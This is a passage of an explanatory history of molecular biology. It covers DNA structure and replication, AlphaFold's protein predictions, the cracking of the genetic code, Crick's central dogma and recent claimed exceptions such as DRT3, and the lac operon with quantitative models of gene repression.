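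The last step was mostly chemistry. Two of the bases, A and G, are large, and the other two, T and C, are small. Two large bases would make the helix bulge, and two small ones would not reach across it. Watson moved cardboard cut-outs of the bases around on a table and found that A paired with T has the same overall shape as G paired with C. This pairing explained why the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, using the chemist's technique of chromatography, had found equal amounts of A and T in DNA, and equal amounts of G and C. A chain can have any sequence of bases, but its sequence determines the sequence of its partner. Watson and Crick remarked that this suggested how the genetic material might copy itself.

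Watson and Crick wrote that their structure would remain unproved until it was checked against better data. Later that year, Franklin and Gosling's *Evidence for 2-Chain Helix in Crystalline Structure of Sodium Deoxyribonucleate* (1953) provided the first independent confirmation by showing that the drier A form is also a double helix.

### Weighing the copies

In semiconservative replication, the two chains separate and each serves as a template for a new partner, so every new molecule should contain one old chain and one new one. Macmillan's *The Meselson-Stahl Experiment*, a textbook script, describes two alternatives. In conservative replication, the old molecule stays intact and the cell makes a new one. In dispersive replication, old and new material alternate along every chain.

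Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, tested these ideas by making old DNA heavier than new DNA. They grew *E. coli* for 14 generations on a heavy isotope of nitrogen, then added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen and took samples as the bacteria multiplied. They spun DNA from each sample in a solution of caesium chloride, a dense salt, for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute. Spinning makes the solution denser towards the outside, and DNA gathers in a band where the solution's density equals its own. Heavy and light DNA differ in density by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, less than 1 per cent, but form separate bands.

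The hypotheses predict different bands:

| Hypothesis | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconservative | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One-quarter heavy, three-quarters light |
| Dispersive | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl found a single half-heavy band, which ruled out conservative replication. After two generations, they found equal amounts of half-heavy and light DNA, as only the semiconservative hypothesis predicts. Heating the half-heavy molecules to 100 °C split them into a heavy part and a light part, each with about half the original molecular weight. This split also ruled out a copying scheme proposed by Delbrück, who submitted the paper to the journal.

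Meselson and Stahl did not claim that the two parts were Watson and Crick's single chains. Salmon DNA had not split when they heated it in the same way, and they could not yet explain why. According to the review *Escherichia coli DNA replication*, newer methods have made the details of copying look far more complex, but the semiconservative model still generally holds across all domains of life.

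### From measured structures to AlphaFold

Many proteins do not form good crystals, but cryo-electron microscopy does not need them. Researchers freeze the molecules so quickly that the water around them has no time to crystallise. The microscope takes many thousands of faint images of molecules lying at different angles, and a computer sorts and combines them into one three-dimensional structure. The images also preserve the phases, which X-ray film does not record. From about 2013, better electron detectors made the method precise enough to rival crystallography.

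Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. It held about 170,000 structures by the time Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The network also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded chain.

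In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, half of AlphaFold 2's predictions placed the protein's backbone to within about 1 Å. The next best method had a typical error of almost 3 Å. Biologists had hoped for decades that physics would let them calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. AlphaFold 2 made useful predictions without a compact theory of this kind. Its predictions depend on tens of millions of learned weights, and it does not describe the steps in which a protein folds.

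AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Assessments of that year's contest, published in 2025, found that predicting the overall shape of a single protein domain (a compact part of the chain) was almost a solved problem. Entrants did much worse on RNA molecules unlike any known structure, and often failed to predict how antibodies attach to their targets.

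Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill, of the University of Basel, showed in 2025 that a correct prediction need not reflect the underlying physics. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, and used a computer to replace the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of what holds ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still put it there. Another Basel group tested such programs on about 2,600 structures released after the programs' training data ended, and found that they were less accurate on structures that differed more from the training examples. The programs seem to have learned the usual binding sites better than the physics that holds molecules there.

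### Instruments, ideas and money

AlphaFold is strong evidence that instruments matter, since decades of measurement made it possible to predict structures without the expected theory. The early history gives less support to the claim that the important instruments came from physics. Of the eleven founders of molecular biology whose training Olby lists, only three had trained simply as physicists. He also credits biochemists with indispensable techniques, including chromatography and protein sequencing methods. Rheinberger considers small-scale tools, such as test-tube experiments and radioactive tracing, as important as the big machines.

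The historian Pnina Abir-Am saw the physicists' instruments as a source of power. In her account, as reported by Olby, members of a prestigious science invaded a less prestigious one, but molecular biology succeeded because of biological thinking. Olby accepts that status mattered but doubts that the physicists' work ever lacked biological thinking. *The Logic of Life, the Creation of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (Cozzoli, 2023) quotes François Jacob on a related point, that scientific advances often depend less on a new instrument than on looking at things from a "different angle".

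Other historians stress patronage. Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) examines how the Rockefeller Foundation and Caltech shaped what American biologists studied. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am is more sceptical and thinks the Foundation sped up the shift towards molecules in the life sciences but did not directly create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s.

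Funding affected which tools biologists could use, and when. In 1938 the Rockefeller Foundation gave Columbia University $71,500 to trace heavy atoms, including heavy nitrogen, through animals. Twenty years later Meselson and Stahl put heavy nitrogen into DNA, but they knew which bands to look for because Watson and Crick had proposed a way for DNA to copy itself.

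## The genetic code and the central dogma

The double helix suggested how a gene copies itself, but not how it specifies a protein. A chain with four kinds of base had to determine the order of twenty kinds of amino acid. People could state this puzzle without knowing much biochemistry, and for several years physicists, chemists and mathematicians tried to solve it on paper.

### Gamow's diamonds

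George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, published the first detailed proposal for a genetic code in 1954. He supposed that proteins form directly on DNA. According to *Discovery of Proteomic Code with mRNA Assisted Protein Folding*, the bases along a groove of the double helix would form cavities of different shapes, each attracting one kind of amino acid. An enzyme would then join the amino acids lined up in the groove.

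Each cavity was a diamond with a base at every corner. The left and right corners held the two members of a base pair, and the top and bottom corners held one base from the pair above and one from the pair below. Gamow counted two diamonds as the same if flipping one gave the other. That left two possible base pairs, A with T or G with C, and ten combinations of top and bottom bases, four with the same base twice and six with different bases. Together they made 20 kinds of diamond, the same as the number of amino acids.

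Neighbouring diamonds shared corners, so each base pair helped to specify three successive amino acids. This overlap seemed to suit the similar spacing of bases in DNA and amino acids in a protein chain, the same match that had misled Astbury. But overlap restricts which amino acids can be neighbours. If the triplet ABC specifies one amino acid, the next triplet must begin with BC, and only four triplets do. Similarly, the triplet before ABC must end with AB, which again leaves only four possibilities.

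Sydney Brenner used this restriction in *On the Impossibility of All Overlapping Triplet Codes in Information Transfer* (1957). He took the protein sequences that biochemists had worked out and counted the different neighbours of each amino acid. An amino acid with 17 different neighbours on one side, for example, needs at least five triplets, because each triplet allows only four. These minimums added up to more than the 64 triplets that exist, so Brenner could rule out every overlapping triplet code without knowing which amino acid any triplet stood for.

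Crick had a different objection to Gamow's scheme. In a 1955 note to the RNA Tie Club, a 20-member discussion group led by Gamow, he argued that no nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) could form cavities that fit particular amino acids. He and Brenner proposed instead that an enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which finds its place on the template by base pairing. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, points out that when Crick presented this idea in public in 1957, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were already finishing their paper on isolating such a molecule, now called transfer RNA. With an adaptor in between, a triplet need not fit its amino acid, so the shapes of the molecules no longer helped theorists much in guessing the code.

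### The comma-free code

If triplets do not overlap, the cell needs a way to find where each one begins. The sequence ACAGUC contains ACA and GUC, but also CAG and AGU. (RNA uses the base U where DNA uses T.) Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two solutions in *Comma-less Codes*, another note for the club. The cell might start at one end and work along the chain three bases at a time. Or perhaps only some triplets stand for amino acids, and reading from the wrong place never produces one of them. Crick and his colleagues had no evidence for or against the first solution, so they explored the second.

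Their problem was to find the largest possible number of meaningful triplets. AAA cannot be one, because two in a row give AAAAAA, in which AAA also appears out of step. Excluding all four uniform triplets leaves 60. These form groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others. If ABC has a meaning, then BCA and CAB cannot have one, since ABCABC contains both. At most one triplet from each group is therefore available:

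(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

One code that reaches this maximum consists of all triplets whose second letter is later in the alphabet than the first and whose third is no later than the second. Two such triplets have C in the middle, six have G and twelve have U, which makes 20. Any triplet that straddles two allowed ones breaks one of the conditions. In ACAGUC, which joins ACA and GUC, the second letter of CAG is earlier in the alphabet than its first, and the third letter of AGU is later than its second.

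This was elegant, but the agreement with the number of amino acids was weak evidence. Gamow had also derived 20 from different assumptions, and in both cases the theorists already knew the number they wanted. Crick and colleagues were fairly cautious. They wrote that the result might conceivably have some biological importance but was a nice problem in any case, and they began the note with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument". The published version, *Codes Without Commas*, came out in 1957.

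### How experiments solved the code

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, two biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, added artificial RNA made of one repeated base, U, to an extract of *E. coli* that could still make protein. According to The Scientist, each of their tubes contained a different radioactive amino acid, and only the tube with phenylalanine gave a radioactive product. A run of U's therefore coded for a run of phenylalanines.

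UUU cannot stand for anything in a comma-free code, so this result refuted the theory. It would have done so even if the code did not use triplets, since a word made of one repeated letter is ambiguous at any length. *A role for circular code properties in translation* notes that a weaker version of the idea has survived. In a "circular" code, the right place to start reading can still be found, but sometimes only after reading several triplets.

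The evidence for triplets came from phages. In the same year, Crick, Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin studied a gene that phage T4 needs to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another. They could therefore grow mutants on the second strain and test whether the gene worked by looking for plaques on the first. They produced the mutations with proflavin, a dye they believed made the phage gain or lose single bases.

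An English sentence of three-letter words shows what they expected:

- **Original:** THE CAT ATE THE RAT
- **One letter added:** THE XCA TAT ETH ERA T
- **One added, one removed later:** THE XCA TTE THE RAT

If a cell reads from a fixed starting point in groups of three, an added base garbles everything after it. Removing a base further along puts the reading back in step, so only the stretch between the two changes remains garbled. The phage could tolerate this because the first part of the gene was not essential.

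Crick and his colleagues called their first mutation plus and those that compensated for it minus. They didn't know which was the addition and which the loss, but the argument doesn't require it. A plus and a minus close together usually gave a working gene. Two pluses did not, and neither did two minuses. But three pluses together restored the gene, as did three minuses, so the cell must read the bases in groups of three. (Strictly, the number could have been a multiple of three, if each mutation had added or removed more than one base.)

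The same experiment suggested that most triplets stand for amino acids. Between a plus and a minus, the cell reads the wrong triplets. If only 20 of the 64 possible triplets stood for amino acids, the probability that all five in a random stretch would do so is (20/64)⁵, or about 0.3 per cent. If 61 did, the probability would be (61/64)⁵, or 79 per cent. Combinations of a plus and a minus worked far too often for only 20 triplets to stand for amino acids. The cell also turned out to read from a fixed starting point, the solution that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside in 1956.

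Several laboratories then raced to find the meaning of each triplet. Har Gobind Khorana, a chemist, made RNA with repeating patterns. A chain of alternating U and C, for example, contains the triplets UCU and CUC, and produced a protein in which serine alternated with leucine. Nirenberg and Philip Leder found that a single triplet was enough to make the matching transfer RNA, carrying its amino acid, stick to a ribosome, the structure on which cells assemble proteins. By 1966 the table was practically complete, and in 1967 Brenner, Crick and others showed that the last doubtful triplet, UGA, was a stop signal. Sixty-one triplets stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. The number of triplets per amino acid varies from one for tryptophan to six for leucine.

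Theorists could not have derived the table of the genetic code from a counting argument. Crick suggested in 1968 that many of its entries might be accidents of early evolution, which became fixed because any change would have altered too many proteins at once. If so, the theorists were looking for a logical reason for a table that was partly a historical accident. They did much better when they asked what kinds of process were possible.

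### Crick's central dogma

Crick introduced the central dogma in a lecture at a symposium in London on 19 September 1957. He defined the information in a gene as whatever determines the order of a chain of units. He argued that the order of bases in a nucleic acid determines the order of amino acids in a protein, and that the protein chain then folds by itself. The central dogma was a separate claim, which he had written down in October 1956: "Once information has got into a protein it can't get out again."

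Crick admitted that the direct evidence for the central dogma was negligible, and compared himself to cosmologists, who also theorise on little data. "Dogma" was an unfortunate name for such a speculation. Crick had misunderstood the word until the French biologist Jacques Monod explained it to him.

Between DNA, RNA and protein there are nine possible transfers of sequence, if one includes the copying of each from itself. Crick (1970), in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, sorted them into three classes:

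| Class | Transfers | Where they occurred, as far as Crick knew |
|---|---|---|
| General | DNA to DNA, DNA to RNA, RNA to protein | In practically all cells |
| Special | RNA to RNA, RNA to DNA, DNA to protein | The first two in some cells infected by viruses, the third only in a test-tube system containing the drug neomycin |
| Unknown | Protein to protein, protein to RNA, protein to DNA | Nowhere |

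The central dogma is the claim that the transfers in the last row never happen. Crick meant it to cover the "residue-by-residue" transfer of a sequence in present-day organisms (a residue is one unit of a chain). He did not mean it to cover copying errors, how cells control the rate of each process, or the origin of life.

Students usually learn a different version of the central dogma, in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. Cobb traces it to earlier writers and to Watson's 1965 textbook, *Molecular Biology of the Gene*, which popularized it. The textbook version describes the usual route from gene to protein, while Crick's statement rules out certain routes, so evidence against one may not count against the other. Cobb's *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, published by Asimov Press, quotes a 2003 letter in which Crick asked the biologist Phil Sharp to call the textbook chain "Watson's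 Dogma" if he planned to lecture on its exceptions.

### The claimed exceptions

Reverse transcriptase is the best-known case. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore reported that certain tumour viruses contain an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template, and *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Central dogma reversed". Crick replied that he had never ruled this out. His 1956 sketch had already included RNA to DNA among the transfers he thought possible, and he had given the same answer to a questioner in 1964. *Cancer: From a Genetic Disorder to a Systemic Disease*, published in 2025, still repeats the misreading, listing the enzyme among the discoveries that forced biologists to revise the dogma.

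RNA editing causes more trouble for the textbook chain, because it can make a protein's sequence differ from the one its gene encodes. Human liver cells make a large protein that carries fat in the blood. In intestinal cells, an enzyme changes one C to U in the messenger RNA for this protein, which turns a triplet for glutamine into a stop signal. The resulting protein is only about half as long. The enzyme alters one base at a site it recognises, but it does not copy its own amino acid sequence into the RNA. In the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, editing is far more extensive and inserts many U's, but other RNA molecules guide the insertions. Crick allowed this kind of transfer, from RNA to RNA.

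Variant codes are even less of a problem for the central dogma. In human mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its usable energy, UGA stands for tryptophan instead of marking the end of a protein. Some bacteria and other single-celled organisms have other variations. These variants show that the code is not universal, as many biologists had expected it to be, but information still passes from RNA to protein.

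Before 2026, the closest thing to a real exception was the prion, a misfolded protein that causes diseases such as scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in humans. In 1970, Crick named scrapie as a possible problem for the dogma because nobody knew what the infectious agent was. When Stanley Prusiner coined the word "prion" in 1982, he suspected that the abnormal protein might prompt cells to make new protein like itself. A protein that specified the sequence of another would have contradicted the dogma. But later research showed that a prion changes only the shape of proteins the cell has already made from its genes, not their amino acid sequence.

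If "information" included a protein's shape, prions would violate the central dogma by passing their shape to other proteins. But Crick had already written in 1956 that he meant the sequence, so he did not choose this narrower definition to avoid the problem.

In epigenetic inheritance, a cell or organism passes on a pattern of gene expression without changing its DNA sequence. Cells attach small chemical groups to DNA, which can keep a gene from being copied into RNA, and in some species small RNA molecules carry similar effects to the next generation. Epigenetic inheritance is consistent with Crick's central dogma because no protein dictates a new sequence of bases, and Crick had excluded the control of genes from his claim.

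### A protein that specifies DNA

In 2026, two groups independently reported a more serious challenge from DRT3, a system that bacteria use against phages. Alex Gao's group at Stanford published first, in April, followed by Wang, Yoneyama and colleagues (2026) in *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA*. One of the system's enzymes, DRT3b, makes a DNA strand of alternating C and A without any nucleic acid to copy.

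Wang and colleagues used cryo-electron microscopy to find out how. The strand grows from an amino acid near the end of the enzyme's own chain. Two other amino acids control which base comes next. A glutamate at position 22 bonds with an incoming A and repels G and T. An arginine at position 241 bonds with a newly added C, which favours A as the next base. If the last base was an A, the arginine has no room beside it and moves forward, where it favours C. The strand therefore alternates between A and C. A second enzyme, DRT3a, uses an RNA template to make a strand of alternating T and G, and the two strands pair into a double helix. Other bacterial enzymes normally break this DNA down. When a phage blocks those enzymes, the DNA accumulates and the infected cell stops growing, which keeps the phage from spreading.

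Researchers disagree about what this means for the dogma. Samuel Sternberg, who led the second study, told ScienceAlert (*Scientists Discover a Bizarre New Way Life Can Make DNA... Without DNA*) that information in the amino acid sequence is "in a very literal sense" translated into DNA. Rafael Pinilla-Redondo of the University of Copenhagen, quoted in LatestLY's *DNA Had One Rule. Bacteria Didn't Get the Memo*, denies that the system breaks the dogma. Niazi (2026) agrees in *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, arguing that the enzyme makes a single repetitive product whose sequence depends on the geometry of its active site.

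Pinilla-Redondo and Niazi are right if the central dogma is taken as Crick worded it. He was concerned with residue-by-residue transfer, in which each unit of one chain determines a unit of the other. DRT3b has 667 amino acids, but it uses the same few over and over, and the order of the rest does not appear in the DNA. There is also no sign of a code from amino acids to bases. When Wang and colleagues replaced the glutamate or the arginine with other amino acids, the enzyme mostly stopped working or made less of the same repeat. They did not get a different sequence, which they would have if the DNA were a translation of the protein.

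Cells also have enzymes that add the bases C, C and A to the end of transfer RNA without a nucleic acid template. Wang and colleagues cite these enzymes as a related case, though none produces a long, regular repeat. If a protein that determines a fixed sequence were enough to refute the dogma, these much more common enzymes would already have refuted it.

Sternberg's description does have some support in the looser definition in Crick's lecture, where information is whatever determines the order of units. DRT3b determines an order, although a very simple one. A second system, DRT7, may be simpler still. According to *Antiviral reverse transcriptase–primase synthesizes protein-templated DNA*, a preprint of April 2026, it uses a protein template to make a strand of only T's. Nobody has found a clear exception to the central dogma, which would be an enzyme that accepted many different proteins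 and made a correspondingly different DNA sequence for each.

### Why the generalisation lasted

In 1957 Crick had no evidence that information passed from RNA to DNA or directly from DNA to protein, but he knew of no strong chemical reason against either. So he decided "to play safe" and rule out only transfers from protein. If he had ruled out every transfer that nobody had observed, the discovery of reverse transcriptase thirteen years later would have proved him wrong.

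The chemical reason is that DNA and RNA use nearly the same bases. Each base pairs with a partner, so either kind of chain can serve as a template for the other, and an enzyme can copy every base in the same way. Amino acids do not pair like this. To make a protein from RNA, a cell needs the ribosome and a set of enzymes that each recognise one amino acid and attach it to the right transfer RNA. The ribosome matches bases with bases and does not have to identify the amino acids.

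This machinery could not work in reverse, because it identifies each amino acid before adding it to the chain. A cell would need separate machinery to unfold the protein, recognise each of the twenty kinds of amino acid, and add three suitable bases for each one in the chain. Crick saw no trace of such machinery and no reason why cells should need it.

Reverse translation is conceivable even though the genetic code is redundant. Six triplets specify leucine, and the one used in the original gene cannot be inferred from the protein, but Crick pointed out in 2002 that a cell translating backwards could always use the same one. The new gene would differ from the old one and still produce the same protein. Crick thought that finding reverse translation in even one kind of living cell would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology".

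Cobb suggests that organisms would have gained little from rewriting their DNA in response to the environment in any case. Doing so would be slow, and difficult to undo if conditions changed back. A bacterium does better to carry genes for digesting several kinds of food and make the enzymes for each only when that food is present.

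## The lac operon: one regulatory system worked out in full

Jacques Monod had been studying how bacteria choose between foods since before the Second World War. For his doctoral thesis of 1941, he gave them mixtures of two sugars and measured how fast they multiplied. *E. coli* given glucose and lactose grew quickly until the glucose ran out, paused, and then grew again on the lactose.

During the pause the bacteria make β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose into two simpler sugars. Without lactose, a cell contains very little of the enzyme. *Strains with the Promoter Deletion L1 Synthesize An Altered lac Repressor* reports that inducers, the substances that switch on production, can raise it nearly 1,000-fold. Monod's group found that an inducer need not be food. IPTG, an artificial relative of lactose, is a strong inducer even though the enzyme cannot split it. Something other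 than the enzyme therefore had to detect the sugar.

### The mating experiment

Monod had two useful kinds of mutant bacteria. Z⁻ mutants cannot make working β-galactosidase, while I⁻ mutants make it whether or not an inducer is present. Monod suspected that I⁻ cells produce their own inducer. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had turned to biology after the war, visited Paris and suggested instead that normal cells might produce an inhibitor, which the inducer disables.

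Monod tested these ideas at the Pasteur Institute between 1957 and 1959 with François Jacob and the American biochemist Arthur Pardee, as Mishra recounts in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility'*. They used bacterial mating, in which one cell passes DNA to another but almost none of its other contents. According to The Scientist's *The lac Operon*, Jacob and others had already interrupted matings to work out the order of genes.

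The donors had normal I and Z genes (I⁺Z⁺), and the recipients had mutant copies of both (I⁻Z⁻). Without an inducer, neither strain makes the enzyme, because the donors' Z gene is switched off and the recipients' Z gene is broken. The donors were sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and to phage T6, while the recipients resisted both. As Memorial University of Newfoundland's *PAJAMO Experiment* explains, this difference let the researchers measure enzyme production in the recipients alone.

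Within minutes of receiving the Z⁺ gene, the recipients were making β-galactosidase at the full rate. An hour or two later they stopped, unless the researchers added an inducer. If I⁻ cells made their own inducer, production should have continued. Szilard's suggestion explained the result. The recipients contained no inhibitor at first, so the new Z⁺ gene was active, but the I⁺ gene that came with it gradually produced enough inhibitor to shut it down. The reverse cross combined the same genes, but the I⁺Z⁺ recipients of the I⁻Z⁻ genes never made the enzyme without an inducer, because they already contained the inhibitor.

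The speed of the response also counted against the view, held by many biologists, that each gene builds its own specialised ribosomes, which would have taken time to accumulate. Because the gene worked at full speed within minutes, it was more likely that short-lived copies of it went to ribosomes that can make any protein. The historian Horace Judson, quoted in the *Historical Bibliography*, credits the experiment with leading Crick and Brenner to the theory of messenger RNA.

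### The operon model

Jacob noticed that a dormant phage behaves similarly, since something in the host cell keeps its genes switched off. In 1961 he and Monod proposed one mechanism for both. The I gene produces a repressor, which binds to a stretch of DNA called the operator and prevents transcription of the genes beside it. The inducer binds to the repressor, which then comes off the operator. The lactose operator controls three neighbouring genes, Z, Y and A. Y specifies a permease, a protein that carries lactose into the cell, and A has a minor role. Jacob and Monod called a group of genes controlled together in this way an operon.

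Their evidence came from bacteria that carried a second copy of the region on a separate piece of DNA:

| Mutation | Effect in a cell with one copy | Effect when a normal second copy is present | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I⁻ | Enzyme made all the time | Normal control returns | The I gene's product can travel to another piece of DNA |
| Iˢ | Enzyme never made | Enzyme still never made | This repressor no longer responds to the inducer |
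| Oᶜ | Enzyme made all the time | Genes beside the faulty operator stay on, while those on the other piece respond normally | The operator is a site on the DNA and has no product that travels |

With only one copy of these genes, I⁻ and Oᶜ mutants look the same because both make the enzyme constantly. Adding a normal second copy restores control only in the I⁻ mutant, since the repressor it makes can act on both copies, while an operator affects only the genes on its own DNA. Jacob and Monod inferred all this from crosses and enzyme measurements, without having seen a repressor.

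### Finding the molecules

Jacob and Monod guessed that the repressor was RNA. It was hard to isolate because a cell contains only about ten copies. Walter Gilbert, who had trained as a theoretical physicist, and the biochemist Benno Müller-Hill searched for a molecule that binds IPTG. They put bacterial extract in a bag whose pores let IPTG through but not proteins, and placed the bag in radioactive IPTG. Slightly more radioactivity collected inside the bag than outside. *Isolation of the Lac Repressor* (Gilbert and Müller-Hill, 1966) identified the substance responsible as a protein. *The lac operator is DNA* (Gilbert and Müller-Hill, 1967) showed that this protein binds to DNA carrying the operator and that IPTG releases it.

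The model was also incomplete. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes genes, attaches only weakly to the lac promoter, its binding site at the start of the operon. A protein called CRP helps it attach, but only when CRP is bound to a small molecule, cyclic AMP. Cells make more cyclic AMP when glucose is scarce. Textbooks therefore say that the operon is on when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues, in *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments*, call it ironic that the operon from which Monod derived a theory of repression also needs an activator.

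The textbook account of Monod's original observation needed correcting as well. In 1996 Toshifumi Inada, Keiko Kimata and Hiroji Aiba found about as much cyclic AMP in cells growing on glucose as in cells growing on lactose. Adding more cyclic AMP did not remove the pause in growth, but disabling the repressor did. Glucose mainly works by stopping the permease from bringing lactose in, so the repressor stays on the operator. This correct explanation of the two-step growth curve came 55 years after Monod's observation, even though thousands of biologists had studied the operon.

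The operon also has three operators. The main one, O1, overlaps the start of the Z gene's transcript, O2 lies about 400 base pairs further along, inside the Z gene, and O3 lies about 90 base pairs before O1. The repressor has two heads that can each bind an operator, and when it binds two at once, the DNA between them forms a loop. If the repressor then comes off O1, it stays close by and soon binds again. Stefan Oehler and colleagues reported in 1990 that removing either O2 or O3 weakens repression two- or threefold, but removing both weakens it more than fiftyfold. According to the model in *Self-consistent theory of transcriptional control in complex regulatory architectures*, the activator CRP helps the repressor by making loops between O1 and O3 easier to form.

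In 1996, thirty-five years after Jacob and Monod's paper, Mitchell Lewis and colleagues published crystal structures of the repressor alone, bound to IPTG and bound to DNA. The structures showed how the inducer makes the repressor release the operator. The protein consists of four identical chains, arranged as two pairs in a V, and each pair forms one of the heads. IPTG binds far from the DNA but shifts the parts of each pair so that they no longer fit the operator.

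### Counting repressors

A diagram of these parts shows whether the operon is on or off, but not how much expression changes if a cell has twice as many repressors. A short calculation from statistical physics can predict that change for a simplified operon with one operator and no loops. *Transcriptional regulation by the numbers* (Bintu, Buchler and colleagues, 2005) applied such models to bacterial genes.

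Suppose that a cell has R repressors, and that each is always somewhere on the DNA, which offers N ordinary binding sites besides the operator. First treat each repressor as having one head. If all of them are on ordinary sites, and R is much smaller than N, the number of possible arrangements is about

N^R / R!

If one is on the operator, only R − 1 remain to be placed, so there are N^(R−1)/(R−1)! arrangements. But the operator holds a repressor more tightly than an ordinary site does. Let ΔE be the energy of binding at the operator minus the energy at an average ordinary site, which makes it a negative number. Each arrangement with an occupied operator is then more probable by the factor e^(−ΔE/kT), where kT is again the typical energy of heat motion. Dividing the second total by the first gives the odds that the operator is occupied:

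(R/N) e^(−ΔE/kT)

The real repressor has two heads, and the model treats them as independent, so 2R replaces R. If the odds of occupation are x to 1, the operator is free for a fraction 1/(1 + x) of the time. RNA polymerase can start only when the operator is free. The fold-change, which is expression with repressors divided by expression without them, is therefore

fold-change = 1 / (1 + (2R/N) e^(−ΔE/kT))

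This last step assumes that transcription is proportional to the time polymerase spends on the promoter, and that polymerase is there too rarely to interfere with repressor binding. Polymerase occupies this promoter about 1 per cent of the time.

The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, each of which can count as the start of an ordinary site, so N = 4.6 million. For O1, ΔE is −15.3 kT, and e^15.3 is about 4.4 million. A cell with 11 repressors has 22 heads, so the odds are 22 × 4.4/4.6, or about 21 to 1, and the fold-change is 1/22, or 0.045. Eleven molecules among millions of possible positions are enough to cut expression by more than 95 per cent. The same 11 repressors have much less effect on a gene with one of the weaker operators:

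| Operator | ΔE | Fold-change with 11 repressors |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | −15.3 kT | 0.045 |
| O2 | −13.9 kT | 0.16 |
| O3 | −9.7 kT | 0.93 |

### How well the formula predicts expression

Oehler and colleagues built bacteria with a single operator before anyone used them to test this formula, and Phillips and colleagues reproduce their measurements. The number of repressors rose from 50 to 900, so the formula predicts that repression should have strengthened by a factor of roughly 18. It strengthened by a factor of 24 with O1, from 200-fold to 4,700-fold, and by a factor of 15 with O2, from 21-fold to 320-fold. The formula was about right, but these experiments were not designed to test it precisely.

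Garcia and Phillips (2011), in *Quantitative dissection of the simple repression input–output function*, tested the formula more strictly. They built strains whose repressor numbers differed by a factor of about a hundred, measured expression, and used the formula to predict the number of repressors in each strain. Then they counted the repressors using antibodies. The predictions agreed with the counts while the fold-change varied over nearly four orders of magnitude.

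Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling*, added the inducer. They used a model that Monod had proposed in 1965 with Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which a protein flips between an active and an inactive shape and the inducer prefers the inactive one. The share of repressors that are active at inducer concentration c is

p(c) = (1 + c/K_A)² / [(1 + c/K_A)² + e^(−ε/kT) (1 + c/K_I)²]

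Here K_A and K_I measure how weakly the inducer binds to the active and inactive shapes, and ε is the extra energy of the inactive shape. The squares appear because each head has two sites for the inducer. Multiplying 2R by p(c) in the fold-change formula gives expression at any inducer concentration.

Razo-Mejia and colleagues took ε from earlier data and fitted K_A and K_I to a single strain, getting 139 micromolar for K_A and 0.53 micromolar for K_I. The inducer therefore binds about 260 times more tightly to the inactive shape. They then predicted the responses of 17 other strains, with different operators and repressor numbers, before measuring them. For the cell with 11 repressors and O1, the formula gives about 5 per cent of full expression without inducer and 97 per cent with plenty of inducer.

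The model agreed very well with the data overall, and fitting to any of the other strains would have given nearly the same constants. But the strains with O3 and those with the most repressors deviated systematically from its predictions. Adjusting the binding energies and repressor numbers improved the fit for these strains, but the model still did not match how steeply expression in the O3 strains responded to the inducer.

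Belliveau (2018), in *Quantitative Dissection of the Allosteric and Sequence-Dependent Regulatory Genome in E. coli*, extended the approach to DNA sequence. He estimated how much each base in the operator contributes to binding energy, designed about 30 altered operators, and accurately predicted the gene expression each would produce.

These successes do not prove every assumption behind the formula. Phillips and colleagues show that a model based on rates of binding and unbinding, which does not assume equilibrium, gives a formula of the same shape, so measurements of fold-change at different repressor numbers cannot distinguish the two models. The tests also used simplified bacteria. Phillips and colleagues call the one-operator system the hydrogen atom of gene regulation, but unlike hydrogen, it does not occur naturally, and they had to make it by removing the loops from the lac operon.

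### All-or-none induction

The formula gives average expression, but individual cells can differ greatly. In 1957 Aaron Novick, a physical chemist who had worked with Szilard, and Milton Weiner gave *E. coli* low concentrations of an artificial inducer. They found intermediate amounts of β-galactosidase in the culture because some cells were making the enzyme at full speed and the others were making almost none. Their descendants mostly stayed in the same state for many generations, although all the cells had the same genes and surroundings.

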